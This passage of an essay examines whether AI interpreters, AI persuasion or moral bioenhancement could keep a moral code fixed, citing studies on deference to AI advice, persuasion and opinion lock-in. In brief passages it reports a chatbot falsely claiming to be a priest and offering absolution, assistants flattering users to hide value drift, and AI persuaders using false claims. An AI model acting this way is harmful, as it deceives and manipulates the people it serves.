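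Some of this may be due to style. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) found that 299 American adults preferred GPT-4's moral reasoning to that of human writers. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, points out that the human writers were undergraduates and attributes the AI's advantage to its writing style. Meincke and colleagues reduced the difference in style by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate. However, an interpreter that writes like a wise judge could still make bad rulings.

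People can also admire advice without taking it. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, tested whether advice changed people's moral judgments. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, they asked it in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It argued sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against. They then showed one of these answers to Americans who had to judge a dilemma in which a runaway trolley would kill five people. In one version, a bystander could divert the trolley onto a track where it would kill one person. In the other, he could stop it by pushing a large stranger off a bridge.

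The advice changed people's judgments in both versions. In the bridge version, most people agreed with whichever advice they had read. It made little difference whether they thought the advice came from ChatGPT or from an unnamed moral adviser. Afterwards, 80 per cent said they would have made the same judgment without advice, but the judgments they said they would have made also depended on which advice they had read. The researchers analysed only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could correctly say who had advised them and what the advice was, so the effect on less attentive readers may differ.

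Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used more ordinary dilemmas in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. In one, you have promised to sell your uncle an old laptop for $200 when somebody online offers $300. The researchers had GPT-4o write arguments for both choices, but told some participants that a philosopher had written them. Among 189 people in Britain, those who read the selfish advice gave answers roughly 13 to 15 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than those who read the unselfish advice. Participants considered the philosopher more reliable than the AI, but his advice didn't influence them more.

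In a second experiment, with 490 people, some participants first dealt with an AI that gave absurd advice. For example, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant to one person whose teammates weren't doing their share. Participants thought poorly of this AI and said they would be less willing to follow it. Yet its sensible-looking advice about the laptop or a used car influenced them about as much as advice from an AI that had been helpful all along.

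The third experiment, with 663 people, compared different reasons for the same selfish recommendation. Good reasons worked no better than a bare recommendation followed by a summary of the dilemma. Ridiculous reasons, such as the claim that laptops may become sentient and feel underappreciated, moved people about seven points away from the recommendation. The researchers hadn't predicted this effect and treat it cautiously. They conclude that people check whether each piece of advice looks good enough and defer to it if it does.

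*Justification optional*, a later experiment by Krügel's group with 1,269 people, also found that adding reasons to the advice made no difference, whether it came from a chatbot or a human. It suggests that people take advice partly because it offers an easy way out of a dilemma. That might be true of a trader who doesn't know which crew is in the right, but it is less likely to be true of the crews, who each know what answer they want.

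The effects are also smaller than the word "defer" suggests. On the laptop experiment's scale, zero was the midpoint between the two choices. Good reasons and bare recommendations together moved the average answer from 25 to 17, so the average participant still leaned towards the unselfish choice. The participants also did not stand to lose $100, let alone something as valuable as ten kilometres of coast.

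### Granting it authority

An interpreter has authority only if people accept its ruling when they would have ruled differently. People seem most reluctant to accept an AI's ruling in such cases. In the main experiment by Meincke and colleagues, with 642 participants, people who hadn't seen any advice preferred to ask an AI in only 27.4 per cent of dilemmas. People who saw both answers favoured the AI's in 46.8 per cent of choices when the sources were shown and 53.7 per cent when they were hidden.

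The researchers acknowledge that a change in the question may explain some of the rise from 27 to 47 per cent. They asked the first group whom they would rather get advice from, and the others which answer was more useful. The rise doesn't necessarily show that people lose their prejudice once they see how good the advice is, because someone can think a chatbot's answer is more useful and still want a person to decide.

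Many people are also reluctant to involve AI in religion. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 73 per cent of Americans said AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God. These attitudes could change quickly as people get used to AI, and people often do things in private that they disapprove of in surveys.

People also accept AI verdicts more readily when the verdicts suit them. In *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, Liu and Moore found that participants were more willing to act on an AI's recommendation, and thought it fairer, when it fitted their existing beliefs. So traders with no stake in a dispute might accept most rulings, while those who already sympathized with the losing crew would decide that the AI was wrong.

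### What religious authorities allow

Most religious bodies that have considered what AI may do for believers allow it to supply information but not to issue rulings. Egypt's Dar al-Ifta, the state institution that issues fatwas (Islamic legal opinions), has forbidden Muslims to rely entirely on AI to interpret the Qur'an. iAfrica's *Egypt’s Dar al-Ifta Bans Use of AI Tools Like ChatGPT* reports that it objected because AI systems combine sources that may contradict one another and no scholar oversees the result. Ata's *Can Muslims use AI to interpret holy Quran?* reports that Egypt's Grand Mufti, Nazir Ayyad, told Muslims to consult established commentaries or trusted scholars instead. But in a speech covered by Sada El-Balad's *مفتي الجمهورية*, he said that AI could help a mufti, though it couldn't relieve him of his responsibility to study a case and decide it.

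However, scholars can answer only a limited number of questions. Dar al-Ifta issued nearly 3,500 fatwas through its own app for Muslims abroad in 2024. Qatar's religious affairs ministry now runs Fatwa Chat, a service available on WhatsApp and Telegram. IslamOnline's *Katara Tech Forum 2026* (2026) reports that Fatwa Chat searches more than 400,000 verified fatwas, can process questions in several dialects and refers new or complicated ones to human muftis. A robot at the Grand Mosque in Mecca answers visitors' questions and connects them to senior clerics by video when a question is too complex.

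These systems mostly repeat what scholars have already decided. This could help people consult and remember a code. But a universal code would most need an interpreter for cases its earlier followers never faced, which the Qatari service leaves to people.

Catholics have made a similar distinction. *Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican document from January 2025, holds that a human being, unlike a machine, is truly a moral agent who can take responsibility for a decision. Catholics can still consult Magisterium AI, a privately built service that answers questions from Church documents and cites them. In 2024 an American group, Catholic Answers, went further and presented its chatbot as a priest, Father Justin. The chatbot claimed to be a real priest and offered a user absolution. After complaints, the group removed the character's collar and the title "Father" within days.

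In October 2026, religious representatives from 20 countries met in Kazakhstan and adopted an ethical code for the use of AI in religion, according to Qazinform's *Secretariat of World Religions Congress adopts climate and AI ethics documents*. The code has 11 principles, including human oversight, and is not legally binding. The official who presented it said that AI "cannot become a spiritual authority", as quoted in Report's *Two documents on religion, climate change and AI presented in Astana* (2026). The faiths were thus able to agree on rules about AI, including that it shouldn't make the final decisions.

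They were discussing scripture and worship, though. A bishop or mufti might not mind an AI deciding which crew reached a beach first. The objection would be stronger if the code's followers held it sacred, as the communities that kept their codes longest often did.

### Whether the rulings would match

One interpreter produces agreement only if it gives everyone the same answer. The contradictory answers that Krügel and colleagues collected came from a model released in 2022, but later models' answers also depend on wording. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* describes a study that compared 285 Americans with four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, on 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems of cooperation. The models favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did. They also had a bias towards answering either "yes" or "no", which people didn't.

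Suppose an AI interpreter tends to answer "no". It may answer "no" both when the first crew asks "May the second crew stay?" and when the second crew asks "Must the second crew leave?", which would give each crew a ruling in its favour.

Even a small amount of random variation would cause trouble. If an interpreter gives its usual ruling 95 per cent of the time, two crews who consult it separately will get opposite rulings in

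2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095

or nearly one case in ten. A crew that expects to lose could also keep rewording the question. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of producing the other answer, it would have a better than even chance of getting one within 14 attempts.

The interpreter could answer a hundred versions of each question and go with the majority answer. This would remove most of the random variation, but not a bias that affected most of the versions. The crews could instead submit a single agreed description of the facts. They would then have to agree whether to write that the first ship "reached" the coast or "sighted" it, which may be what they were arguing about.

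Newer models remain sensitive to how a prompt presents a position. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) tested moral reasoning with prompts framed as suggestions, instructions or memories. Using an instruction instead of a suggestion affected GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4, among others, but the estimated effect was more than five times as large for GPT-5.4 as for GPT-4o. Updating the model could therefore change how much the framing of a case affects the ruling, even if the code stayed the same.

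Models from one developer can disagree too. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* used dilemmas in which a driverless car must hit one of two groups. OpenAI's o1 resembled GPT-4o, which strongly preferred to save pedestrians over passengers. The smaller, cheaper o1-mini showed little preference between pedestrians and passengers, but it almost always saved the larger group. A community that could afford only o1-mini might live under different rules from one that used o1.

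A model's moral judgments may also depend on the language of the question. In 2024 Zhijing Jin and co-authors put trolley problems to 19 models in over 100 languages and found that the models' agreement with human preferences varied considerably between languages. This is only indirect evidence about whether models answer consistently across languages, because human preferences also vary between countries.

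Islamic law shows why identical answers may not be what people want. Omar Amer, a master's student at a university in Mali, put 30 questions to ChatGPT and Bard and compared the answers with established legal opinions. According to a report in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, one answer was that Muslims could combine two daily prayers only while travelling or during *hadana*, a family-law term for the care of children. The schools of law do disagree about combining prayers because of rain. The Shafi'i school allows it for both the afternoon and the evening pairs, the Maliki and Hanbali schools only for the evening pair, and the Hanafi school ordinarily for neither. Google renamed Bard in 2024, so some of these answers may come from old models, and better ones might avoid the outright mistakes.

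Even a model that knew every school's position would have to choose one or report them all. If it chose one, followers of the other schools could complain that it presents one legitimate view as the only truth, as critics already do in Prothom Alo's *যে ৫ কারণে এআই থেকে পাওয়া ‘মাসআলা’ গ্রহণ করা যাবে না*. Reporting them all would leave the disagreement unresolved. The same article recalls that Muhammad allowed an old man to kiss his wife while fasting but forbade a young man to do so, because of their ages. A good interpreter of such a rule has to give different people different answers to the same question.

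### Rival interpreters

A community that disliked an AI interpreter's rulings could switch to another AI. A few people may be able to adapt an existing model to a different set of texts in a few weeks, whereas founding a rival church takes clergy, buildings and years of effort. In early 2023, several Indian developers independently released chatbots based on the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture.

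With enough rivals, nearly everyone can find support. If five interpreters are each equally likely to favour either crew, and they decide independently, the chance that each crew can find at least one on its side is

1 − 2 × (1/2)⁵ ≈ 0.94

However, people who trade with one another have a reason to settle on a single interpreter. A trader who uses an unpopular one may deal with a crew that everybody else is shunning, and they may then shun him too. The same pressure keeps people driving on one side of the road, and it might make one interpreter dominant without anyone imposing it. The pressure would work best on small groups, because a losing side that made up a third of humanity could adopt its own interpreter and still have plenty of people to trade with.

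People could also give AI a less ambitious role. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes the view that AI should prompt people to examine their assumptions and reach their own conclusions, instead of acting as an arbiter. That would reduce the worry about deference and might improve people's judgment. But people who reason for themselves often reach different conclusions, so this kind of adviser would not provide the uniform interpretation that a code without a ruler would need.

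### Who could change the interpreter

If everyone did accept one interpreter, the people who trained it would have great power over the code. Bishop Benjamin Hoadly told George I in a 1717 sermon that whoever has absolute authority to interpret a law is its real lawgiver, not the person who first wrote it. A developer who wanted to let a robot claim land for its owner could leave the land rule unchanged and train the interpreter to count a robot's landing as an arrival.

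Developers may change an AI's rulings without intending to. The study PsyPost reported on also compared versions of the Llama 3.1 model, and its results suggest that the biases come largely from the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot. A company trying only to make its chatbot more polite might therefore change who wins land disputes.

The Qatari state already holds several of these powers. It owns Fanar, the AI platform behind Fatwa Chat, and its religious affairs ministry runs the service. IslamOnline reports that the ministry has also built a system that transcribes Friday sermons and scores them on nine criteria, including whether preachers cite their sources properly. A ministry official described the system as a way to help preachers improve rather than as traditional monitoring. A government could use the same tools to find out which preachers depart from the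 approved reading.

Communities could look for unwanted changes by putting old cases to each new version of the AI. If an update reversed the ruling in one case out of a thousand, they would need to test about 3,000 randomly chosen cases to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one reversal. Old cases wouldn't show how the new version would rule on future inventions. Deliberate changes would also be harder to spot because some rulings would differ between versions by chance.

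If the interpreter were an open model, whose files anyone can download, it would be hard to replace secretly. Two communities could confirm that they had the same interpreter by comparing short digital fingerprints of their files. But nobody can yet predict all of a large model's rulings by reading its files, so a bias its makers had trained into it could remain hidden. Anyone could also modify an open model, which would make rival interpreters even easier to produce.

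If people froze the model, its makers could no longer amend the code through it, but they also couldn't correct its mistakes. Like any stored interpreter, it would depend on whoever described new inventions to it. After a few centuries, its followers might speak a language missing from its training data and depend on translators, much as Catholics once depended on priests who could read Latin.

Joint control would let people correct the interpreter without having to rely on one developer. Suppose ten religious and civic bodies must all approve any update, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of approving a plainly needed correction. All ten would approve it only about 35 per cent of the time. If seven votes were enough, the correction would pass about 99 per cent of the time, but seven bodies could also change what the code meant for the other three. Those three could keep running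 the old version, and everyone who traded with both sides would have to decide whose rulings to follow.

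## Whether AI persuasion and teaching could keep a code fixed

An interpreter can tell people what their code means, but someone first has to persuade each generation to believe in it. Governments have long tried to do this through schools, and economists have measured some of the results.

### What schools have achieved

The Nazis ran German schools for twelve years. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) used surveys from 1996 and 2006 to measure how much of that teaching remained half a century later. One question, quoted in Voigtländer and Voth's *Taught to hate*, was whether Jews try to exploit their status as victims for financial gain.

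People who grew up under the Nazis were much more antisemitic than those born earlier or later. They were two to three times as likely as the general population to give extreme answers to a whole range of questions. Voigtländer and Voth found that average opinions of Jews were also much worse among people born in the 1920s and 1930s, so a few fanatics can't explain the result. Age can't explain it either, because the oldest people surveyed were less antisemitic than those who had been children in the 1930s.

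Parents, youth groups and the war also influenced these children, so it's hard to isolate the effect of their lessons. Voigtländer and Voth conclude that schooling probably did more than radio or cinema. It worked best in districts that had supported antisemitic parties before 1914. Voth told The Jerusalem Post (Sokol, 2015) that indoctrination can last surprisingly long but has to fit with something people already believe.

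So people can keep what they learned at school for fifty years, even after the government that taught it has fallen and its successors have condemned it. But Germans who grew up after the war were much less antisemitic, although many had parents who had been through Nazi schools. Those parents passed on only part of their indoctrination once schools stopped teaching it.

China offers a cleaner test of schooling because its government introduced new high-school politics textbooks province by province between 2004 and 2010. In *Curriculum and ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University students from 29 provinces who had started high school between 2006 and 2009. As a made-up example, suppose one province switched books in 2007 and another in 2008. If trust in officials rose by 8 points between the 2006 and 2007 entrants in the first province and by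 3 points in the second, the 5-point difference would be attributed to the new books. This comparison removes the effects of lasting differences between provinces and of nationwide changes.

Students who had used the new books trusted officials more, thought bribery was less common, considered China more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets, all as the government had intended. They knew that the Party had political reasons for what it taught, and they could read other views online. But the books had no clear effect on national identity, and support for protecting the environment, which the government had wanted to raise, fell if anything. The students invested less in stocks and bonds but didn't clearly behave differently in politics, where they had few chances to act. They were also a small elite, and Cantoni and colleagues surveyed them only a few years after their lessons.

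### What AI persuaders can do

AI could tutor every child individually and argue with anyone who doubted the code. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a short conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20 per cent on average, and that the effect remained two months later. This was striking because many psychologists had thought such beliefs were nearly immune to evidence.

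Kobi Hackenburg and co-authors then tested what makes a model persuasive, using 19 models, 707 political issues and nearly 77,000 people in Britain (*Science*, 2025). Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and the right instructions up to 27 per cent. Tailoring arguments to the listener mattered much less. The most effective approach was to supply a lot of information, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

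*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. The persuaders chatted with members of the public about ten British policy questions, typically for 14 minutes. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved people on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat on an unrelated topic.

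| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from writing more and faster. It wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people who heard more false claims were hardly any more likely to think they had been lied to. An AI could therefore use bad arguments to defend a moral code or to attack it.

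When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In another experiment, AI raised over three times as much extra money for charity as professional fundraisers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

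People would talk to an AI teacher more than once, though. A drop from 12.9 points to 1.9 over ten months means losing about 17 per cent of the remaining effect each month. If every conversation added another 12.9 points, people who had one a year would be only a little over one point above their original view just before the next one, while people who had one a month would be about 60 points above it. The monthly figure is surely too high, because people who already agree have less room to move, and the effect may fade fastest in the first few weeks. Nobody knows yet whether repeated conversations add up in this way, but how often people talk to an AI could matter more than how well it argues.

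Adopting a moral code also takes much more than changing an opinion about a policy. To uphold the land rule, a trader has to be willing to lose sales and to apply the rule to cases nobody has discussed with him. The charity experiment came closest to testing this, but its participants were adults deciding only how much of a £1 bonus to give away. To find out whether AI tutors can instil a lifelong code in children, researchers would have to follow those children for decades, as the German surveys in effect did.

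### Models that learn from their own pupils

Chatbots might keep people's beliefs fixed even if no one uses them to persuade. A chatbot learns people's views from their writing and ratings, repeats those views to millions of users, and then learns from what those users write next. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* models this loop mathematically as *n* people who each estimate an unknown quantity, using their own noisy measurements and the answers of one shared AI whose only information is what they have told it.

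Let *x* be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and *y* the weight each person gives to the AI's. Everyone treats the AI as an independent source, so people count their own evidence again when it comes back to them. The group becomes permanently certain of a wrong answer if

*nxy* > 1

With 100 people, it is enough for *x* and *y* both to be slightly over 0.1. If both are 0.2, then *nxy* is 4, and old evidence counts four times as much after each trip round the loop. It soon outweighs new measurements, so the group's belief freezes near wherever the early errors left it. We can't tell from the theorem how far from the truth that will be.

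In a world of eight billion people, the condition is easy to meet only if the AI adds up everyone's confidence. If it takes an average instead, each person's weight is 1/*n*, so *nxy* equals *y*, and beliefs freeze only if people trust the AI more than themselves. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* notes that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows.

The same researchers also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy played an expert who summarized those opinions for the group. One topic was whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed by her own ideals by not retiring from the US Supreme Court after a second cancer diagnosis. The group's average opinion began near the middle of the scale, but after 200 rounds nearly all the opinions were close to 0.9, where 1 is the most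 extreme view on one side. Opinions on the other topics also ended near one extreme or the other.

Averaging the opinions would have left the group in the middle, so something in the language model must have pushed it towards an extreme. A loop like this could make everyone agree on a moral code while changing the code itself. But GPT-4.1-Nano played every part, so the result may reflect that model's behaviour more than people's. The simulated people also never encountered any new evidence.

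*The Lock-in Hypothesis* looks for evidence from real users in WildChat, a year of conversations between about 167,000 people and ChatGPT models. The researchers measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages. If the loop exists, variety should start to fall faster when a new version trained on more recent human data replaces an old one. It did after all three replacements they could study. Over the whole year, however, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety after an update, but only two were statistically significant.

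A new version differs from the old one in many ways, so the fall in variety may have nothing to do with what it learned from users. The new version might refuse more questions about religion, for example, or attract people who want help with spreadsheets. The researchers say they aren't certain of the cause. People's questions to a chatbot are also only a rough guide to what they believe.

### The trust trap

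People might be expected to abandon an assistant that holds them back. The model by Tomašev and colleagues, in which personal assistants delay changes in their users' values, shows why they might not. It treats a person's values as a point in space and the assistant's picture of those values as another point. If the distance between the two is *d*, the person relies on the assistant with probability

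e^(−5*d*²)

on the default settings. At a distance of 0.5, people use it about 29 per cent of the time, so they do drop an assistant that misunderstands them.

But users judge the assistant only by how well it matches their own values. Suppose circumstances change steadily by 0.002 per step. The delays of 40 and 120 steps calculated earlier then leave the user's values 0.08 behind circumstances with a weak assistant (α = 0.1) and 0.24 behind with a strong one (α = 0.5). In both cases the assistant's estimate of those values is only 0.02 behind them, so the user relies on it 99.8 per cent of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, in which the user and the assistant fall behind together and their agreement makes it seem that nothing is wrong.

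Flattery makes the trap harder to escape. If an assistant hides 90 per cent of the mismatch by agreeing with whatever the user says, a user at a distance of 0.5 will rely on it 88 per cent of the time instead of 29 per cent.

A trust trap slows change without making people alike, but an extension of the model can bring them closer by adding values that the developer chooses for all assistants. Suppose two groups never speak to each other and their circumstances favour opposite values, +1 and −1. If their assistants are purely personal and circumstances stay the same, the assistants eventually match their users and stop influencing them, and the groups settle at +1 and −1. If the developer's values are at 0 and influence each assistant as strongly as its user does, the assistants keep pulling their users towards 0 permanently. The groups then settle at +0.5 and −0.5 with weak assistants, and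 at about +0.17 and −0.17 with strong ones.

Assistants might also become alike without a common developer. Tomašev and colleagues simulated two strangers whose assistants learned from each other's output. The assistants converged when they learned much faster from each other than from their users. Developers already train models partly on text that other models wrote, so assistants could come to teach the same code without anyone planning it, though it isn't clear that this would be the code people started with.

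We can't tell from any of this whether a code would survive for many generations. Members of the simulated population never have children or die, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that the model is reasonable only within a generation.

### Whether AI is making people more alike

Experiments on writing give some support to the worry about uniformity. In 2023 Vishakh Padmakumar and He He had people write essays alone, with the original GPT-3, or with a version trained on human feedback. Only the feedback-trained version made different people's essays more alike, mostly through the text it contributed. The parts people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before.

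AI can change writers' opinions as well as their sentences. That same year, Maurice Jakesch and co-authors asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society, with a model that suggested text favouring one side. The suggestions affected both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. A single biased model could therefore shift many people's opinions in the same direction. But the survey came straight after the writing, so it can't show whether the new opinions lasted.

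Language models seem to differ from one another less than their users do. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2025 study of 15,000 people in five countries, in which people's preferences varied substantially more than the answers of different language models. If people came to think like the models they talk to, the range of opinion would shrink. So far, there is much better evidence that models are alike than that they are making people's moral values alike.

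### Persuaders on every side

Personalization could split a code instead. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* argues that a personalized model only shrinks the echo chamber, from one that contains everyone to one for each user. Beliefs could freeze inside each chamber, leaving people with permanent convictions but no shared code. In one version of Tomašev and colleagues' model, people ignore anyone whose values differ too much from their own, and the population can then settle into clusters, each with its own norms.

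Rival developers could push such groups further apart. If the two groups at +1 and −1 now had some contact, at the model's default strength, contact alone would bring them to about +0.33 and −0.33. If both also used strong assistants from one developer with values at 0, they would settle at about +0.13 and −0.13. If each group instead used equally strong assistants from a developer that shared its values, they would settle at +0.75 and −0.75.

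AI also gives would-be reformers a way to argue more persuasively, at least in text, than a world debating champion. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48 per cent of people who had opposed a position supported it after talking to AI, compared with between 24 and 34 per cent after talking to the various human persuaders. A persuasive campaign might therefore win a rival norm enough supporters for conformity to start helping it spread.

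Defenders of the code could use the same models. If both sides argue equally well, the side that people hear from more often may win. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that exposure to digital content varies far more than its persuasiveness, and that even a very persuasive AI has to reach people. This favours an established code, whose followers already run most of the schools and choose most of the assistants. This advantage would help less against a movement that began among the users of one popular chatbot.

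### Who would keep the rivals out

AI teaching would therefore be most likely to keep a code uniform if nearly everyone talked often, from childhood, to the same model or to models with the same built-in values. There would also need to be few rival persuaders. A government could arrange this by licensing some models and blocking the rest, but it would then be acting as the ruler that the code was meant to make unnecessary.

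A dominant AI developer could do much of this persuasion and teaching without a government. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the companies that build persuasive AI could tilt public arguments by choosing which positions their models will argue for. Equal access to the models would not prevent this. A company that decided what most of the world's children heard about right and wrong would hold the kind of central power that a ruler-free singleton is supposed to lack, even if it never punished anyone.

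Parents might instead settle on one AI tutor by custom. If it were an open model and they refused any update that changed its moral teaching, no company could alter the lessons. But they would also have to stop their children from talking to other models. Breaking this custom would be harder for neighbours to notice than missing church, because a child could do it in a bedroom, on a device that looks like everyone else's. Neighbours would have to monitor one another's devices or rely on someone to write software that did it for them.

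## Whether values could be fixed through the body

Moral bioenhancement is the use of drugs, genetic change or brain stimulation to make people behave more morally. In the earlier model of a self-enforcing code, nobody had to watch a person whose guilt at cheating outweighed what they gave up by being honest. A treatment that made everyone feel more guilt could therefore replace much of the monitoring by neighbours.

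The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made the best-known case for seeking such treatments in a 2008 paper and a 2012 book, *Unfit for the Future*. For most of history, people lived in small groups where everyone knew one another, and their tools affected only what was nearby. *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (Persson and Savulescu, 2011) suggests that human moral psychology still fits those conditions, although a few states can now destroy the world and perhaps millions of people will be able to do so this century.

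Persson and Savulescu also argue that it is easier to harm than to help. Most drivers could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, but few will ever have the chance to save as many. So even if very few people want to cause a catastrophe, some of them will have the means. Persson and Savulescu doubt that education can improve people fast enough, because people often know what is right and still don't do it. They want to use biomedical techniques to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, which they think have a biological basis. They admit that these techniques aren't imminent and may come too late.

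Persson and Savulescu's main critic, the philosopher John Harris, argues in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010) that the only reliable methods of moral enhancement for the foreseeable future are upbringing, education and treatments that improve thinking in general. They reply that better thinking won't help someone who already knows what he ought to do but lacks the motivation.

### The God machine

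In *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine* (2012), Savulescu and Persson imagine a computer that monitors everyone's thoughts and can change them within nanoseconds without anyone noticing. It intervenes only to prevent gravely immoral acts such as murder, torture and rape. Someone about to decide to commit murder changes his mind or forgets the idea, but the machine doesn't stop petty theft. They don't expect anyone to build such a machine in the foreseeable future, and they don't count it as moral enhancement, because it blocks bad decisions without improving anyone's motives.

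Harris objects that people need the "freedom to fall", a phrase he takes from Milton's *Paradise Lost*. He thinks only someone who could have done wrong can be virtuous. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) answer with the example of a person who stays in a room because she likes it there and never learns that the door is locked. They argue that she stays freely, and that someone who never wants to kill likewise refrains freely, even if the machine would have stopped him. They accept that the machine takes away the ability to commit atrocities, but think saving the victims matters far more.

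The philosopher Robert Sparrow raises an objection that bears more directly on whether a code could do without a ruler. In *Better Living Through Chemistry?* (2013), he borrows Philip Pettit's example of a slave whose kindly master never interferes with him. The slave still isn't free, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. A machine that can rewrite any intention has the same power over everyone, however rarely it uses it.

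Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review the machine's rules. But some acts, such as torturing innocent people, would stay on the forbidden list permanently, and if members of the assembly began to decide to remove them, the machine would change their minds too. This would lock in those prohibitions almost perfectly and put a machine in command of the world. The machine would also have to interpret its list. If the two expeditions fought over the coast, each convinced that the other was an armed thief, the machine would have to decide which side was innocent before it knew whose minds to change.

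### Who would choose the treatment

People would have to agree on which dispositions are moral before they could strengthen them. Sparrow points out that the drug ecstasy can make people feel compassion, but that they may then behave worse in situations that call for an abstract principle or concern for distant strangers. Under the land rule, for example, a sympathetic trader might sell food to a crew that had taken too much coast, because the crew's children looked hungry. The boycott would fail if enough traders did the same.

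In *Moral Enhancement Won't Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To Be Desirable*, Andersson (2014) raises what is usually called the bootstrapping problem. If people are too flawed to be trusted with powerful technology, they may also be too flawed to be trusted with moral enhancement. Flawed people can sometimes correct themselves, as when a heavy drinker decides, while sober, to take a drug that will make alcohol unpleasant. But the drinker chooses for himself, whereas whoever designed a treatment for the whole world would be choosing for everyone else. Sparrow adds that a drug to make people docile would probably be easier to develop than one to make them act for the right reasons.

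In 2008 Persson and Savulescu thought that safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory, like education or fluoride in the water, because the people who most need it are the least likely to want it. They later moved away from this view, according to *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* (2020). Compulsion would need somebody to approve the treatment, keep records and deal with people who refused. The bioethicist Parker Crutchfield expects those people to face fines, exclusion from parts of society or even prison. A world body with these powers over everyone would in effect be a government.

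Crutchfield concludes that a compulsory treatment should be secret. In *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert* (2019), he imagines doctors giving it to children with their vaccines, without telling the parents or recording it. Only a few people would know. Nobody could refuse, so nobody would have to be punished. He counts this as a gain for liberty as well as safety. He grants that secrecy reduces transparency and that discovery might destroy public trust. His argument also assumes that the treatment works, is safe and is necessary to prevent a catastrophe.

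Crutchfield says that the people in charge need not be a government but would need excellent coordination and control. A small group that secretly changed the motives of everyone on Earth would hold more power than most rulers have had, and nobody could depose it. The secret might not last long, though. If 50 people knew it and each had a one-in-1,000 chance per year of revealing it, the chance of keeping it for 50 years would be about 8 per cent. Crutchfield suggests that administrators who took the treatment themselves might be more strongly motivated to keep quiet. But they might also find it harder to deceive everyone they knew.

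Voluntary treatment would avoid both problems but would miss some dangerous people. In the earlier example of a thousand people who could each end civilization, making all of them ten times less likely to act cut the risk over a century from 63 per cent to nearly 10. If only 900 accepted a treatment with that effect, the risk would be 17 per cent. If the hundred who refused had accounted for half of the original danger, the risk would be 42 per cent.

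Peer pressure might persuade most of the rest if people could check who had taken the treatment. Traders could refuse to deal with anyone who hadn't, much as communities in MacAskill's example might press their members to make their convictions permanent. At present, peer pressure would probably discourage treatment. Specker, Schermer and Reiner (2017), in *Public Attitudes Towards Moral Enhancement*, asked Americans about a programme to increase empathy in a school bully, and found them more troubled by a pill than by a video game with the same aim. If only some people took the treatment, they might also come to think that they should govern those who hadn't. *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement*, also by Sparrow, warns that the debate could revive the idea that some people are naturally more moral than others.

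### What drugs have done so far

Serotonin, a chemical that brain cells use to signal one another, affects how people respond to the prospect of harm. In 2010 Molly Crockett and co-authors gave healthy volunteers a single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the effect of serotonin. The volunteers became less likely to approve of harming one person to save several, but only when the harm was direct and emotionally vivid, as in pushing a man off a bridge. *Normal Human Variation* cautions that the volunteers were judging hypothetical dilemmas, in which the victim was innocent and there was often no commonly accepted right answer.

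Two other findings from the same experiment are discouraging for a self-enforcing code. First, citalopram made people less likely to reject unfair offers in a bargaining game, where rejecting an offer means giving up money to punish the person who made it. So the drug that made people gentler also made them less willing to enforce fairness. Second, the drug had less effect on people with little empathy to begin with, who are presumably the ones a moral treatment would most need to change. *Biomedical moral enhancement for psychopaths* (2024) notes that some writers would force treatment on psychopaths because they do so much harm, but a drug that works best on empathetic people would be of little use for that.

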